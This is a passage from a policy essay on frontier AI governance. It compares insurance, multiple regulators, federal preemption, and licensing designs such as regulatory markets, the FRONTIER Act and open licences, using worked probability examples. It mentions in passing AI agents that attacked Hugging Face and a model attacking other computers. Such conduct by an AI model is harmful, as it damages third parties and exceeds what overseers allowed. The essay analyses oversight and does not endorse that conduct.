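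Catastrophic losses are a harder problem because they can strike many customers at once. An insurer might cover 100 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100 million to a failure of its AI system. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect an average of one claim a year, and reserves of $500 million would be too small only about once in 1,900 years. If all the hospitals use the same model and one flaw affects them all, there is a 1% chance each year that the insurer owes $10 billion. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the shared flaw would bankrupt the insurer, and the hospitals would get almost nothing.

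Insurers usually respond to losses like these by capping or excluding them. After the NotPetya cyberattack spread worldwide in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, and insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck. Lloyd's of London then required its insurers to exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims.

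Even when a policy pays out, the insurer has little extra reason to guard against the largest disasters. If Larkfield's cover stops at $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it will pay first for precautions against the smaller, more likely accident. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear power. American operators have to buy private insurance for each site, and after a large accident all of them would contribute to a common fund of about $16 billion. This gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety. A common fund for the three companies at the AI frontier would spread the loss much less widely than one shared by the owners of more than ninety reactors.

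Insurance is therefore a promising way to reduce ordinary accidents, such as leaks of customer data, but a poor defence against the harms that licences are meant to prevent. If a law required developers to buy cover and no insurer would sell it, the law would act as a ban, and insurers would in effect decide who may develop AI.

### Several regulators or one

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort gave a reason for dividing oversight in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). In their theory, a regulator may hide what he learns about a company in return for favours. When separate regulators each hold only part of the information, each has less freedom to make such a bargain, and keeping them honest costs the public less.

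A simplified example shows why. Suppose Larkfield would gain $30 million if a flaw in its model stayed secret. A single official who finds the flaw can sell his silence for up to $30 million, perhaps as a well-paid job later, so only a reward of about that size would ensure that he reports it. Now suppose two agencies investigate separately, each with a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and nobody knows what the other agency has found. One official's silence is then worth only $15 million to Larkfield, because the other agency has an even chance of reporting the flaw anyway. Half the reward is therefore enough, and the chance that at least one agency finds the flaw rises from 50% to 75%.

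The benefit of using several agencies depends on some officials being open to influence. If all of them were honest, one agency with all the information could do the job at least as well. The benefit also depends on the agencies keeping their findings from the company and not making a joint deal with it.

More overseers also catch more mistakes, but only if they look at different evidence. If each of three regulators has a 40% chance of noticing a problem, at least one will notice it 78% of the time:

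1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

If all three state offices read the same report from Larkfield, and Larkfield has left the problem out, none of them will find it. The three state laws mostly require the same documents, so the three offices will add less protection than three independent checks would.

Divided oversight also costs more. If each of the fifty states required its own $2 million audit every year, a developer would pay $100 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.2% for one that takes in $50 billion. Current state laws require far less duplication. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois borrowed many of its core duties from California and New York. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline can send the same report to California. All three states can also accept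 a report filed under an equivalent federal rule in place of their own, and California and Illinois bar their cities from adding rules on frontier models.

Lawyers nevertheless disagree about the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. For catastrophic risk, the first description fits better so far, but the second may prove right if other states adopt the idea but word their laws differently.

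Overseers can also make conflicting demands. In May 2025 an American judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this went against its promises to users and its duties under privacy law. The order lasted until September. A single regulator could have weighed preserving evidence against protecting privacy, but the court had to deal with the evidence in its own case.

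Gaps between regulators are more dangerous than conflicts between them because no one complains about gaps. Before the 2008 financial crisis, state regulators supervised the insurance companies owned by American International Group (AIG), and a small federal agency for savings banks supervised the group as a whole. Neither stopped one of AIG's units from selling protection against bad mortgage debt that it could not afford to honour. The government eventually committed $182 billion to rescuing AIG.

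Something similar could happen with developers' internal use of AI. California's emergency services office receives summaries of the risks every three months, but it has no laboratory for testing frontier models. The federal testing centre has specialists but can't compel a company to cooperate. The FTC can compel testimony, but its main job is to protect consumers, and a model that Larkfield uses only internally has no consumers. The agencies need each other's information, expertise and legal powers, but no law makes any of them responsible for combining these.

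The states would gain more from sharing a team of technical experts than from adding a fourth state office, which would not solve this problem. Each attorney general would keep the power to investigate and sue. Sharing a team would sacrifice some of the independence that Laffont and Martimort value, since a captured team could mislead every state at once, but the states have little expertise of their own today.

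### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could end most of this arrangement, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told other officials to look for federal funds they could withhold from states. But states were still increasingly regulating AI by June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Illinois passed its law that summer.

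The privacy group EPIC contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November. EPIC is right that a president cannot do so alone. Its claim about agencies is too broad as a general rule, because an agency can override state law if Congress has given it that power. However, no federal statute clearly gives an agency that power over frontier AI. The Justice Department could still persuade a court that a particular state law violates the Constitution, for example by burdening trade between states. The trade argument has looked weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California rule on pork that affected farms across the country.

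The main House proposal is Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, which would override certain state laws for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the override would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models", and that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Roll Call, a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

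The Senate draft of September paired its own override with a duty of care. It would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the elections, Athena Smith (2026) expects the results to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though they could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

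The case for an override is strongest if the federal law is at least as demanding as the state laws it replaces and has an agency able to enforce it. Developers would then deal with one set of rules, and people in the other 47 states would gain the same protection. An override without an effective replacement would remove the duty to publish frameworks and report incidents, and the developers' promises would be voluntary again.

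The exact wording would also matter in court. A ban on state laws that target the development of models would probably leave general consumer protection laws in place, so an attorney general could still sue a company for misleading the public about a chatbot. A suit like California's, over how OpenAI tested its agents, might be easier to challenge, because a company could argue that the state was in effect regulating development. Congress could avoid the dispute by setting a federal minimum and letting states go further, but developers who want a single national rule would gain much less from that.

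## Designs that combine licences with outside oversight

A government could license frontier developers and still let researchers, employees and courts oversee them. Several proposals combine the two approaches, and California enacted a modest version in September 2026. The main reason to combine them is that people inside and outside a company tend to find different flaws.

### What each kind of overseer adds

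Suppose Larkfield's model has many serious flaws, and people outside the company could discover half of them by using the released product. Twenty outsiders test it, and each has a 10% chance of finding any one of these visible flaws. The chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Only half the flaws are visible, so the outsiders find 44% of all flaws. A government inspector with access to Larkfield's internal systems finds 60% of every kind, which is better than all twenty outsiders manage. But the inspector and the outsiders do better still together, because both have to miss a visible flaw for it to escape:

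0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰ × 0.4) + 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 78%

These numbers are invented. The calculation also assumes that one person's failure to find a flaw does not change anyone else's chance of finding it. In practice, testers read the same papers and use the same free tools, so they often miss the same flaws. The next table assumes that people who use the same tests find exactly the same flaws.

| How the twenty outsiders test | Flaws the outsiders find | Flaws found with the inspector |
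|---|---|---|
| Twenty different sets of tests | 44% | 78% |
| Four sets, each shared by five people | 17% | 67% |
| One set shared by everyone | 5% | 62% |

A licensing agency gains little from outsiders who repeat one another's work. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a measure of testing that accounts for this. It adds up the hours that experts spend attacking a model, but discounts hours spent on attacks that others have already tried and gives less weight to testers who lack independence or access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour of testing through a public interface counts for a fifth of an hour with access to the model's full parameters.

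A second inspector, equally good and independent of the first, would raise the total to 84%, more than the twenty outsiders achieve. The outsiders are most useful when the agency fails. If Larkfield deceives the agency, or officials keep quiet about what they find, a second inspector from the same agency may fail for the same reason, but the outsiders would still find 44% of the flaws. They would then need someone with the power to act on their findings.

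### Who does each part of the work

Four designs divide the parts of accountability differently. Company-based regulation can take many forms, so the table uses the FRONTIER Act as an example.

| Design | Who gathers information | Who sets the standard | Who judges | What the consequence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Licensed private regulators | Government sets the goal | Private regulators, which government audits | Fines or new requirements |
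| Opt-in private oversight | Private bodies, in yearly audits | The private bodies | The private bodies | Loss of protection from some lawsuits |
| Company-based regulation (FRONTIER Act) | Licensed verifiers | Congress and the Commerce Department | Verifiers and officials | Fines and emergency orders |
| Open licence | A licensing agency and outside researchers | The agency, in published criteria | The agency, subject to the courts | Refusal or loss of the licence |

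### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set the outcomes, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving them. Hadfield, an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that legislatures lack the technical skill to write detailed rules, but that leaving standards to industry lets unelected engineers settle political questions, such as how much risk the public should bear.

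One of their examples is the danger of a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer, including those with open-weight models, must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would decide which testers could give high confidence that a model does not add to what terrorists can already do. Larkfield could switch to a cheaper or faster tester, but every licensed tester would have to meet the government's standard.

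Developers could capture the private regulators, which depend on them for fees, or the government office that licenses those regulators. Hadfield and Clark hope that a government will find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies. This advantage disappears at the frontier, where there are only three leading developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three customers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. Their design therefore seems better suited to AI products with many suppliers, such as hiring software, than to frontier models.

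A small developer covered by the rule would also have to buy the service. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens. Two investigations a year at that price would cost $800,000 before salaries, or 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 million. OpenAI paid for METR's tokens, so the cost of testing can also make an evaluator depend on the company it evaluates.

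Outsiders would see the government's goals and its list of licensed regulators, but would see the regulators' findings only if the law required publication. A private regulator could stop a release if the government gave it that power. Otherwise, it could only report Larkfield to officials.

### Private oversight in return for legal protection

Ball would make private oversight voluntary and reward developers for accepting it. If a developer met a private body's published standards and passed a yearly audit, nobody could sue it for injury or damage caused by a customer's misuse of its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball argues that AI resembles the telephone network, whose owners do not compensate victims of fraud committed by phone. The comparison works for ordinary fraud, but a model might supply the technical knowledge for an attack, which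 a telephone company does not.

A government commission would license several of these private bodies. If it withdrew a lax body's licence, all the body's clients would lose their legal protection. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing a lenient overseer, since Larkfield would lose its own protection over a careless competitor's mistakes. But if all three leading developers chose the same body, the commission might hesitate to expose the whole frontier industry to lawsuits. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting a private regulator's market share, which would also help with this problem if there were enough developers to divide among several bodies.

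The design also weakens an existing outside check, lawsuits by people harmed. In the example at the start, a hospital sued Larkfield after an attacker stole its records. If Larkfield had been certified, the hospital would probably have had no case, and no court would have ordered Larkfield to hand over its internal documents. Developers would remain liable for their own use of models, so OpenAI would still be liable for its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Ball also considers limiting full protection to smaller harms, such as those under $500 million in damage.

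A small developer would pay nothing if it stayed out of the scheme, though customers might prefer a certified competitor. Clients could capture a private body by hiring its staff or threatening to take their business elsewhere, so Ball suggests limiting how many of its staff come from the industry and making them sell their shares in AI companies. Outsiders would see the standards and which developers had met them. Nobody could stop a release under the scheme, because its strongest penalty is the loss of legal protection.

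An early version of California's SB 813 offered certified developers weaker protection. Courts would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators later removed this presumption, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The final law requires a state agency to take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate independent verification organisations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it together with a law that creates a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

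BSA, a software industry association, noted that August amendments made clear no developer has to hire a verifier. Demand for verifiers in California will therefore have to come from customers, insurers or other laws. This may leave verifiers with little work, but it avoids the danger raised in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

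### Regulating companies in place of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that frontier AI law apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing. They think a threshold based on the computation used to train a model is a poor guide to danger. In 2024 OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Such models improve when they use more computation on each answer, which a training threshold does not count. Officials applying a training threshold would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computation used to create training data.

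Regulating the company also lets the law cover dangers not tied to a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a thief stealing research secrets. But a rule based on spending could miss a laboratory that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan address which companies to regulate but leave open what the law should require of them, which could be a licence or only regular reports. The FRONTIER Act keeps a compute threshold but reserves its strictest oversight for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire and pay a licensed verifier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing verifiers without writing detailed technical standards into law.

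The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the bill requires the verifier to report at least every six months and to send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hide a bad result from the department. It must also publish a summary within 30 days. A small developer would not need a verifier, but its costs would rise sharply if it grew past the thresholds. Letting developers choose their own verifiers creates a risk of capture, and officials' repeated dealings with the same few companies would add to that risk.

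The Secretary of Commerce could stop a release by emergency order. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the government could not use any other federal power to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would partly answer Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, which argues that new safeguards would not matter if the administration kept the opaque export control power it used against Fable and Mythos. Officials might still be able to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

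The bill would also bar states from imposing their own new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. State attorneys general could still receive federal reports and sue over violations. The bill would strengthen federal inspection but stop states from trying stricter rules.

### A licence open to every qualified applicant

A licence does not have to limit the number of competitors. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) contrasts two kinds of permission from the Federal Communications Commission. Broadcasters need exclusive licences because their signals would otherwise interfere with each other, and licence holders have gained economic and political power. But any manufacturer can sell an electronic device that meets the commission's published limits on radio signals, which applied even to the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo.

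An agency could license AI developers the way the commission certifies devices. It would publish its criteria and have to approve every developer that met them. Either its own staff or licensed private verifiers could do the testing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory checks before release, considers both options.

Outsiders could compare each licensing decision with the criteria, but established companies could still capture the process by influencing the criteria themselves. They might support a requirement for an expensive kind of secure building that they already own, for example. A small developer would have to pay for security, testing and an application, though the agency could charge fees in proportion to revenue and provide standard tests for free.

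The agency could stop a release only if the developer failed to meet a published criterion. This protects Larkfield from an official who dislikes it, but the criteria may not cover a danger nobody expected. The risk from a toy's radio signal changes little from year to year, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that no existing test measures. An open licence therefore needs a separate, limited power to deal with unexpected dangers.

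### Matching safeguards to harms

The best safeguard depends on which harm of licensing it is meant to prevent, and most safeguards have costs.

| Harm | Safeguard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers can't enter | No cap on licences, and a deadline for each decision | Officials may rush a difficult review |
| Officials reward allies or punish critics | Published reasons and judicial review | A respectable reason can hide an improper one |
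| Only the agency sees the evidence | Researcher access as a licence condition | More people could leak secrets |
| Auditors try to please their clients | A public body assigns and pays auditors | There are few qualified auditors |
| Licensed companies agree to weaken safety or raise prices | Competition enforcement | It may discourage useful cooperation on safety |

A deadline works only if the law specifies what happens when the agency misses it. Automatic approval would let dangerous models through whenever the agency was short of staff, while automatic refusal would let officials block a company by doing nothing. One compromise would let Larkfield release the model to a small group of vetted customers while the review continued, and ask a court to order a decision. In the earlier example, a wait of more than 2.4 months kept a newcomer out, so a 60-day limit could allow it to enter.

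Making researcher access a condition of the licence would help agencies benefit from varied outside testing. METR and other evaluators currently see Anthropic's internal systems because Anthropic invites them. A licence could instead require Larkfield to admit researchers approved by an independent panel, including those who had criticised it. The panel could favour teams that planned to use new methods. For routine audits, the experiment in Gujarat suggests that someone other than the developer should choose and pay the auditor, and that others should recheck some of the results.

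Competition authorities could check whether a licence condition favoured incumbents, and they could investigate agreements to suppress safety improvements. They could not make training cheaper, so enforcement alone would not produce a fourth leading developer.

The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress give the president a limited emergency power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. These limits would apply whichever law the government relied on, and to open-weight models too. The proposal is a response to the secret reviews of 2026. The Center warns, for instance, that officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

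Disclosure may be more useful than judicial review when a restriction is short. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and a court might easily have taken longer to reach a final decision. If the government had published its reasons on the first day, other experts could have tested them at once. Some technical details would still have had to stay secret until Anthropic fixed the weakness.

### Leaks, leniency and emergencies

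Giving more people access to a model increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each of twenty researchers has a full copy of Larkfield's model and a 1% chance a year of having it stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18%. If only three researchers have copies and the rest test the model through a restricted connection, the chance falls to about 3%. Researchers should therefore get only as much access as their tests need. But developers can also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing evidence. The FRONTIER Act sensibly lets developers impose reasonable security rules but requires the verifier to report any important limit on what it could see.

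Private regulators may also attract clients by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark mention the credit rating agencies, whose failures contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. They answer that a government can measure results, withdraw a lenient regulator's licence and get information from its competitors. This could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for officials to compare one regulator's clients with another's.

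Judging regulators by their clients' records works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing one each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 5% chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% under the strict regulator and 60% under the lenient one. Both regulators would probably have a perfect record, although the lenient one's clients were five times as likely to cause a catastrophe each year. Officials would have to test some of the models themselves to discover the difference.

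How the government pays private regulators also affects how carefully they look for unsafe behaviour. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical study of regulatory markets, warns against rewarding them only when they catch it, because companies could adjust to the regulators' efforts and leave them with less reason to invest in better tests. The study favours regular payments that a regulator loses if it misses something it should have caught. This again requires the government to find some of the missed flaws.

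Dividing responsibility can also slow the response to an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that identifies an imminent catastrophic risk has up to 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. That may be quick enough for a weakness that criminals have not found, but far too slow if a model is already attacking other computers. By contrast, the government gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the June directive, but may have acted on poor evidence.

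Overseers can reduce this delay by agreeing beforehand who will do what. Mehta proposes separate response groups for hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each would have a prepared plan, with steps such as cutting a model off from the network. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let private verifiers help with inspections but allow only the government to impose binding consequences. Employees, researchers and verifiers could then alert the same official directly, and that official could order a short suspension without their agreement.
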